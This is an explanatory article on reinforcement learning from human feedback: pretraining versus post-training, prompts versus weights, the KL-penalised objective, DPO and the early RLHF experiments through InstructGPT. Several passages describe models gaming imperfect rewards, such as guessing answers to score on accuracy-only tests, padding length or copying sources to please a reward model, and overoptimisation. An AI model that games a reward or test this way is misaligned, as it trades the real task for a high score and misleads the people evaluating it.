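# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a training stage after pretraining, and when it has to be repeated

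## What pretraining, human feedback and prompts each change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies that build chatbots still use it, alongside newer methods, to make models follow instructions and keep to guidelines. Because RLHF requires a set of human judgements and a training run, it matters whether a developer does it once for a model or has to repeat it for each new use. That depends on the kind of new use, and on the difference between training a model and giving it written instructions.

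### From a base model to an assistant

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" to explain how training sets the weights. Early in training, the model's guesses at the next word are close to random. Training adjusts the weights slightly towards better guesses, and after millions of sentences the model gives "right", "around" and "back" much higher probabilities than words that make no sense there. This first stage, called pretraining, runs over trillions of words from websites, books and code, and produces a base model.

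A base model continues whatever text it is given. Sharon Zhou's 2026 introduction to the subject for O'Reilly uses the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020. Someone who typed "Why do people like golden retrievers?" might get back the same question about labradors, then one about poodles, then the headline of an article on adopting a dog. This output is useless as a reply, but it is quite a good guess at the next few lines of a web page full of links.

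Much stronger base models behave in a similar way. In the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, unrelated news items and a note about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both models could supply the name, but the base model lacked a consistent tendency to treat the words as a question, answer it and stop.

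GPT-3 users worked around this by typing a few sample questions and answers above their own question, so that the most likely continuation was another answer. Zhou describes the trick as effective but brittle, because rewording the question or adding a single space after the "A:" that introduced the answer could make the model repeat the word "dogs" indefinitely. Even a space that a person would ignore can affect the output, because the model receives text in small chunks called tokens, and an extra space can change the chunks.

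Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and RLHF is one part of it. The classic RLHF recipe has three steps, which OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Here, people write good answers to a collection of requests, and the model trains on predicting those answers, much as it trained on web pages before. Afterward, the model answers a question instead of continuing its text.

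Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the best one. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One begins with the Apollo program and its "successful lunar landing"; the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Most people would immediately pick the second, but hardly anyone could write a rule that would pick correctly in every such case, which is why developers collect human judgements. A separate reward model learns from many of these choices to give the preferred answer in a pair the higher score.

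The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot model answers many requests, and the reward model scores the answers in place of human judges, so nobody has to read each one. The training procedure then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting version.

Imitation and reinforcement learning both change the chatbot's weights. The reward model is a separate model that users never interact with, and the developer can keep it for another training run.

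According to Zhou, a model's knowledge of subjects such as the French Revolution or calculus comes from pretraining, while post-training mostly determines which of that knowledge it uses, in what tone, and which requests it declines. This division is rough, since fine-tuning on a new subject can add information, and training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can now take half of the computing used to train a model. Lambert adds that much of what is called "human feedback" today comes from other AI models.

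### Weights and prompts

Post-training of this kind happens before release. Every user's request then runs through the same weights, so all users get the effects of the training without having to ask for them. A prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it, affects the answer to that request but doesn't change the weights.

In a commercial chatbot, the user's question is only part of the prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. OpenAI's instructions override the developer's, and the developer's override the user's. Standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages are usually called a system prompt,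 although OpenAI classes them as developer messages. A shop's customer-service chatbot might have a page of these instructions, which the customer typically never sees.

An instruction in a prompt affects only the requests that include it. Software can add the same system prompt to every request automatically, but the text takes up part of a limited input, and other applications that use the same model don't benefit from it.

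Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that even a base model will act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. One early prompt of this kind put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. Researchers call this in-context alignment. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert ranks prompting lowest on a scale of control over a model's behaviour. He writes that it gets "shockingly far, but not stable", whereas training gives the model traits that carry into every conversation.

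Prompting a finished chatbot also relies on earlier training. OpenAI fine-tuned its models on conversations in the format just described, and it trains them to follow the order of authority among the messages. A chatbot therefore treats "answer only questions about shoes" as an instruction, whereas a base model would continue the text, perhaps with a second rule for the staff of a shoe shop.

### One guideline by both routes

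A developer who wants a chatbot to say when it is unsure can quickly add that instruction to the prompt. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide to limiting false statements that a model presents as fact, advises developers who use Claude models to give them explicit permission to say "I don't know". Its sample prompt asks for an analysis of a possible company takeover based on an attached report, and tells the model to say it doesn't have enough information for a confident assessment if the report lacks what it needs. Anthropic says the technique can "drastically reduce false information", though the guide gives no figures. The developer can add the instruction in a minute and reword it the same afternoon, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect for other developers who leave it out.

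The slow way to make a model follow a guideline is to train it in. OpenAI's Model Spec already says that admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong, but writing this down doesn't change how the model behaves. In the classic recipe, the example answers would include some admissions of ignorance. The people comparing answers would rank an admission above an invented fact, and the reward model would learn to score it higher. Reinforcement learning would then make admissions more probable where they score higher, without a user or developer having to ask for them.

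This works only if the scoring rewards answers that follow the guideline, and often it hasn't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know on any test that counts only right answers, so developers who work towards such tests end up with models that guess.

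The same article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The models differ in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of training on this one guideline. But their accuracy differs by only two points while their error rates differ by 49, which shows that accuracy alone reveals little about whether a model follows the guideline.

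Developers mostly combine training and prompting, and they train some behaviour so that a prompt can change it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers cannot override a small set of hard rules, but most of the other rules are defaults. Truthfulness is a default that takes an explicit instruction to override. Style is easier to change. Under the Model Spec, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

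### Why a conversation does not retrain the model

A chatbot's replies often improve during a conversation without the model being trained, but users can easily mistake this for training. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study based on interviews with 19 ChatGPT users, describes one participant who thought the model was personal to her because its answers had improved within a thread. Another was reluctant to share her account because she thought other people's messages would harm the model's training. Eight participants believed instead that what they typed could help train a model shared by all users, which is closer to the facts. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common either belief is.

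For each new reply in a conversation, the model receives the text so far, including its own earlier answers, and computes the next answer with the same weights. A correction in the user's third message is still part of the input at the tenth. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI cuts the history down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and an early correction can drop out. A correction trained into the weights would not depend on the length of the conversation. Features such as memory and custom instructions can carry a preference from one conversation to another, but OpenAI counts these as parts of the product around the model.

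Conversations can change later versions of a model if the developer trains on them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. It does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on anything from its business products. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation when a user clicks one of these buttons. A rating may therefore affect a later version of the model for everybody. Until then, the weights normally stay fixed, though some developers update deployed models continually.

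### Five meanings of "new use"

People who ask whether RLHF has to be repeated for a new use may mean any of the following.

- A new conversation with the same chatbot. The text starts afresh, apart from the system prompt and anything a memory feature supplies. The weights are the ones that served the last conversation, with all their post-training in them.
- A new application that runs on a prompt. A shop can pay for access to an existing model and write a system prompt for its customer-service desk. The weights stay the same here too, and the uncertainty is over how reliably a prompt can produce the behaviour the shop wants.
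- A kind of task or a language absent from the training. Nobody has altered the weights, but nobody compared answers of this kind either, so good behaviour depends on the training carrying over. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English. A question in Thai was then a new use in this sense, even inside an old application.
- A copy that someone fine-tunes further. A hospital might train a model on its own letters to get the house style. That run changes the same weights that hold the results of the earlier post-training, and it may disturb more than the style.
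- A successor model, or changed guidelines. A new base model comes with none of its predecessor's post-training in its weights, though the developer may still have the old example answers and comparisons. Developers also redo post-training on a base model they already have. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI did this with OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, and raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48. New guidelines can create the need without any new model: OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and acknowledges that training may lag behind an edit.

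A project can fall under several of these cases at once. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a copy of a model for a Finnish-language service has a new application, changed weights and perhaps a language that the original raters never saw.

The evidence on these cases comes from theory, controlled experiments and the records of deployed systems. Theory can show what reinforcement learning must do to a model's answers under stated assumptions, but not how well a real training run meets those assumptions. Experiments can isolate a single change, such as a different prompt or a second round of fine-tuning, though often in models smaller than the ones people use every day. Company documents and release notes cover those larger models, but they tend to report what a developer did without testing whether it was necessary.

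## Theory: what the reinforcement learning step does to a model's answers

Two steps of the classic recipe, fitting a reward model and training the chatbot against it, have short mathematical descriptions. The second description also gives the exact answer probabilities that a perfect training run would reach. Together, the descriptions show what RLHF can add to a model, when a prompt could do the same job, and why developers collect comparisons more than once.

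### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x,y). In each pair of answers that people compared, y_w (the winner) is the preferred answer and y_l (the loser) is the other. For each pair, the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers y_w. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for y_w gives 0.88. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss, which is larger for worse predictions. It is 0.13 if y_w leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if y_w trails by 2.

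This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would change neither the loss nor the policy that training aims for. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The scores also average over people who disagree. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite two well-known RLHF projects in which the people comparing answers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

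### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). The starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, is π₀. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score over the training prompts and the answers the policy gives to them. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the expected reward for each unit of divergence.

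Without the penalty, the best policy would give the top-scoring answer to each prompt every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

With the penalty, the optimum takes a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average of

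r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Since r equals β·log(exp(r/β)), the reward can go inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of

−β · log[π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The product π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) isn't yet a set of probabilities, because it need not add up to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. Fan (2026) reaches the same formula in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* with a Lagrange multiplier, the textbook method for maximising under a constraint.

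The ideal training run multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so the step only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this reweighting as tilting the starting model towards high-reward responses.

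### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a person it has no information about, and that only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up date | 0.70 | 0 | 0.274 | 0.049 |
| "I don't know" | 0.25 | 2 | 0.723 | 0.951 |
| An insult | 0.05 | −2 | 0.003 | 0.00006 |

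With β = 1, the reward factors are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.70, 1.847 and 0.007, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.554, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the factors, so the same rewards change the probabilities much more.

The penalty keeps the policy from always answering "I don't know". At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.44 with a divergence of 0.50, so the objective is 0.94. Always answering "I don't know" would earn the full reward of 2, but with a divergence of 1.39, so the objective would be only 0.61.

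A good answer that starts out very rare may also stay rare. If a fourth answer had a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, its final probability at β = 1 would be just under 1%. A real run might not raise the probability even that much, because reinforcement learning scores the answers that the policy produces, and the policy would hardly ever produce this one.

### The Bayesian reading

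Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to update beliefs on evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their appendix, the evidence is the event that a text is acceptable, for instance inoffensive, and π* is the starting model's distribution over texts given that they are acceptable.

In the birthday example, subtracting 2 from all three rewards doesn't change the result of ideal training. At β = 1, the factors become 0.135 for a made-up date, 1 for an admission and 0.018 for an insult. If the starting model writes drafts and an editor accepts each kind with these probabilities, the accepted drafts will be 27.4% made-up dates, 72.3% admissions and 0.3% insults, the same as after ideal training. The editor accepts about 35% of drafts, so each reply takes nearly three drafts on average.

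A developer can therefore get the effect of the formula without changing any weights, by generating several answers when the model is used and selecting among them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats training and selection as two places to apply the same preferences. Training takes more resources at the start but avoids generating extra answers that are then discarded.

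### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to train without a separate reward model. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy thus implies a set of rewards: it scores an answer highly if it makes that answer more likely than the starting model did. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the reward model's loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the two Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

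−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on the human comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, so DPO takes much less compute. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues, however, that the equivalence between the two methods rests on an implicit assumption.

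DPO still requires a training run for each new base model, and if a developer reuses old comparisons, the answers in them came from a different model. In that situation, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the new model on the preferred answers, which brings its starting probabilities closer to the data.

### A prompt as conditioning

A prompt reweights answers too. Let c be an instruction placed before the question x. If the model's probabilities form one consistent distribution over texts, Bayes' rule gives

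π₀(y|c,x) = π₀(y|x) · P(c|x,y) / P(c|x)

Here P(c|x,y) is the probability that this instruction accompanies this question and answer. Like training, the instruction multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor, in this case P(c|x,y), and rescales. The two give the same result when r(x,y)/β equals log P(c|x,y), apart from a constant for each question. In the birthday example, an instruction to admit ignorance would reproduce the β = 1 column if it were 7.39 times as likely to accompany "I don't know" as a made-up date, and 7.39 times as likely to accompany a made-up date as an insult.

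Real networks are only roughly consistent in this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why they might come close. Documents tend to keep to one subject and style, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Examples in a prompt narrow down the possibilities. The paper's experiments on a small artificial dataset support this mechanism but don't measure how closely a commercial chatbot follows it.

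*Learning without training* (2025) shows that running a model with some context gives the same output as altering its weights in a suitable way and leaving the context out, although the weights don't actually change when the context is used. One fixed alteration might not reproduce a prompt's effect on every question, but a small edit can come close. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model solved 40.8% of held-out problems unaided and 59.0% when a certain phrase preceded them. After edits to its weights, it solved 59.1% without the phrase, and adding the phrase back made no real difference. Putting sixteen worked solutions in the prompt still did better, at 67.4%. These edits were not RLHF, so they show only that a change in weights can have about the same effect as a short prompt.

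The match has limits in the other direction. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that prompt tuning, in which an algorithm rather than a person optimises the prompt, can give a transformer (the type of network behind current chatbots) only a limited amount of new information, however long the prompt. A guideline of a few sentences may fit easily within that limit, but the content of many thousands of human judgements may not. The starting model also matters. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, related training methods made nearly identical updates when the starting model already gave good answers a reasonable probability, but the updates diverged when it didn't.

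Even if a prompt and a training run produced the same probabilities, only the trained change would remain after someone deleted the prompt. Training is a large one-off expense, whereas a 1,000-token system prompt adds a billion input tokens a day on a service with a million daily requests. Only those who can change the weights can train a model, but anyone who writes part of the input can prompt it, so a user's text may conflict with the developer's. In a trained chatbot, the prompt adjusts the probabilities that training produced.

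### Why training needs fresh comparisons

The formula takes the reward as given, but in practice the reward is estimated from comparisons of answers that mostly came from the starting model. Training then shifts the policy towards answers with high estimated scores, some of which are unlike anything people compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words past the point where they help. Gao et al. had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

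To measure the effect, they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its start, its score with the small models kept climbing, while its score with the large one rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed the curve

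R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. DPO doesn't escape the problem by dropping the separate reward model: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits DPO and similar methods.

A strong penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. The alternative is to have people compare the policy's current answers and then retrain the reward model, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) already did during training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, each round adds (d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is b·d·log k higher than for a single round. This assumes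 that every round follows the same curve from its beginning, and Gao and colleagues expect that assumption to fail once the rounds become too short.

More comparisons of the old answers cannot fully replace comparisons of new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the first policy's answers is generally not the best fit for a later policy's, unless it can represent human preferences exactly. More comparisons do help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 raises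 the achievable gain by only about 40%. Their experiments over that range fitted the prediction well, though the preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than people.

In theory, another round with the same reward model adds little. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k ideal rounds, each starting from the last round's result, equal one round with β/k. In the birthday example, two rounds at β = 1 would produce the β = 0.5 column. By this reasoning, a new round is worthwhile only with new comparisons. In the paper's experiments, however, repeated rounds reached a clearly higher true reward than one round with a lower β. The paper's proposed explanation involves how training proceeds step by step, which the formula leaves out.

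*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, with new comparisons in each. When the policy moved very far from its start, its true score collapsed below zero after one round but stayed positive after four. This held even if the reward model saw only the latest batch of comparisons, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. Keeping the comparisons from all the rounds worked better still. Gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the judge was again a model, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

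This argument for repeating RLHF depends on the policy changing during training. A released model has fixed weights, so new conversations alone don't make its training outdated. Its training could become outdated if people start asking for kinds of answers that raters never compared, but that is a question about generalisation.

### What the formula leaves open

The objective averages over the prompts used in training, so the policy's answers to any other prompt don't affect its value. In a real network the same weights handle every prompt, so training on English questions will have some effect on answers in Thai, but the formula can't predict what that effect will be.

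Real training runs also only approximate the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces π* exactly. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that got better results with no KL term, although the formula, taken literally, predicts collapse without one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that stopping early is an implicit penalty, and that results about the ideal limit only suggest what happens in practice.

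Reinforcement learning can make an answer less likely, but it does not reduce the answer's probability to zero. At β = 0.5 the insult in the example has a probability of about 1 in 16,000, so a service that received a million such questions a day would still answer about 60 of them with the insult. A prompt can also make the answer more likely again. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely.

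## The first experiments: from one training run per task to one for all tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Every new task needed its own comparisons and training run. By 2022, OpenAI was using a single run to train a language model for story-writing, summaries, factual questions and most other tasks its customers wanted done.

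### A separate run for each task

In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of the robot or the game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, as in the later recipe for chatbots. They did this separately for each of eight robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons per task, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 per game. A comparison took three to five seconds, so each task or game needed between half an hour and five hours of human work. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' real scoring rules. Results on the games were more mixed, and the Q*bert player never got past the first level.

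The method was most useful for behaviour that people could recognise but could not easily demonstrate or describe with a rule. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. But each new behaviour required training a new network from scratch with new comparisons.

Even within one task, a single early batch of comparisons was not enough. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. A program that knew the true score replaced the human judges in this test, so human error can't explain the result. The team concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

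Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language in 2019. They started from GPT-2, a base model with 774 million parameters that could already write fairly fluent English, and trained it for four tasks. The two style tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a happy tone and to continue one with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each task had its own instructions for the people judging the answers (usually called labellers), its own reward model and its own trained copy of GPT-2.

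Training a model to write in a particular style took relatively few human comparisons. In each comparison, a labeller chose the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the model to the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for happy tone and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. For happy tone, labellers also preferred the model in 77% of cases to one trained against an automatic classifier of product reviews.

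For summaries, the team collected 60,000 comparisons per dataset. The trained models mostly copied from the source. On Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in their summaries were copied whole, and on news articles 98% were. Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble before they started to copy. Labellers preferred these summaries to the original model's 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 91% on news. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, 96% and 84% of the time, which is surprisingly often for a model of that size. A rule that copied the first three sentences did slightly better with the labellers than the trained models did.

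The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not told to penalise copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. When the researchers examined 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. So copying had some value, but the researchers hadn't wanted it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that the model matched the labellers' preferences, which did not always match the researchers' own. A separate run for each task also means writing new instructions each time, with another chance of getting them wrong.

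The 2019 project also tested whether collecting fresh comparisons during training improved the results. In one version, the team kept collecting comparisons of the model's current answers and retrained the reward model 19 times. In the other, all the comparisons were of answers from the original GPT-2. The paper's introduction reports that labellers preferred the version with fresh comparisons 71% of the time on Reddit summaries, but its results table gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news. The advantage is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain, partly because the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs. On the style tasks, fresh comparisons made little or no difference, with preferences split 50–50 on happy tone and 52–48 on description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because the style tasks needed so little data.

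Collecting comparisons continuously was also hard to manage. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and the team often discovered careless labelling only after a run had finished. They planned to collect future comparisons in batches, only between training runs.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted the practice of collecting comparisons in batches and trained only on Reddit posts. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and first learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers then made about 65,000 comparisons. To avoid repeating the 2019 mismatch, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often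 as the researchers agreed with one another.

Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the rate against the same human summaries was 43%. The two models were not compared directly with each other. Length accounts for part of the difference, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5%, which still left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at around 65%.

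The researchers then had the models summarize news articles, without training them on news. The larger RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long. Models that had only learned to imitate the Reddit summaries did clearly worse. The reward model also worked on news. It agreed with labellers' choices between summaries 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

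This was early evidence that comparisons made for one use could serve another, though the two uses were similar. Both tasks were summarising, and a good summary of a Reddit post has much in common with a good summary of a news story. The standard on news was also low, since labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary in the dataset.

For this task alone, reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one GPU, the type of chip used for training, running for 320 days), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues had no budget left to collect an equally expensive set of human-written summaries for the model to imitate. Some of the advantage of RLHF may therefore come from careful human work rather than from comparisons and reinforcement learning.

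The reward model was also reliable only up to a point. The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labellers found that the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Gao and colleagues later measured this overoptimisation with a model as the judge. Stiennon and colleagues say that their three steps, from collecting comparisons to training the policy, can be repeated. They also suggest that a model might need less data if it learned to predict feedback on many tasks together.

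### InstructGPT: one run for a mix of requests

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompting became a widespread way to adapt one model to different tasks around the time of GPT-3's release, although fine-tuning for single tasks remained common. OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 this way for hundreds of applications. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to the whole mix of requests at once and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

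The researchers first needed instructions to train on, since people seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3. Labellers wrote some, partly from the uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI used these to train a first InstructGPT model by imitation alone and released it for testing in early 2021. Most of the later training data came from requests that customers typed into this model. Labellers sorted those requests by use. The examples below are modelled on fictional ones that the researchers wrote to resemble real requests.

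| Use | Share of requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% | Write an advert aimed at parents |
| Open questions | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Answer as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarising | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a seven-year-old |
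| Classification | 3.5% | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
| Questions with the material supplied | 2.6% | Give the moral of this short story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished sentence with no instruction |

About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test labelled the data. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which labellers had also written. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so it was much more efficient than comparing two answers at a time. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 customer prompts and no further human judgements.

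Summarising was a small part of this mix, accounting for little more than a thousand of the customer prompts with rankings. The 2019 project had used 60,000 comparisons for each of its summarising tasks.

The team tested the models on requests from customers who hadn't contributed to the training data. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when the team put a set of examples in front of each request, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and the team used the set that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Labellers also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the large GPT-3.

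On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the material supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for developers using its language models.

The test requests suited InstructGPT, since people had typed them into an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. They also brought in labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. So one training run greatly improved the responses to a new customer's ordinary requests, without anyone having to collect new comparisons for that customer's application.

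The results don't show that the general model was the best option for each customer, because nobody trained a separate RLHF model for advertising copy or for classification and compared it with the general one. A business with one narrow use might have done better by paying for its own training run.

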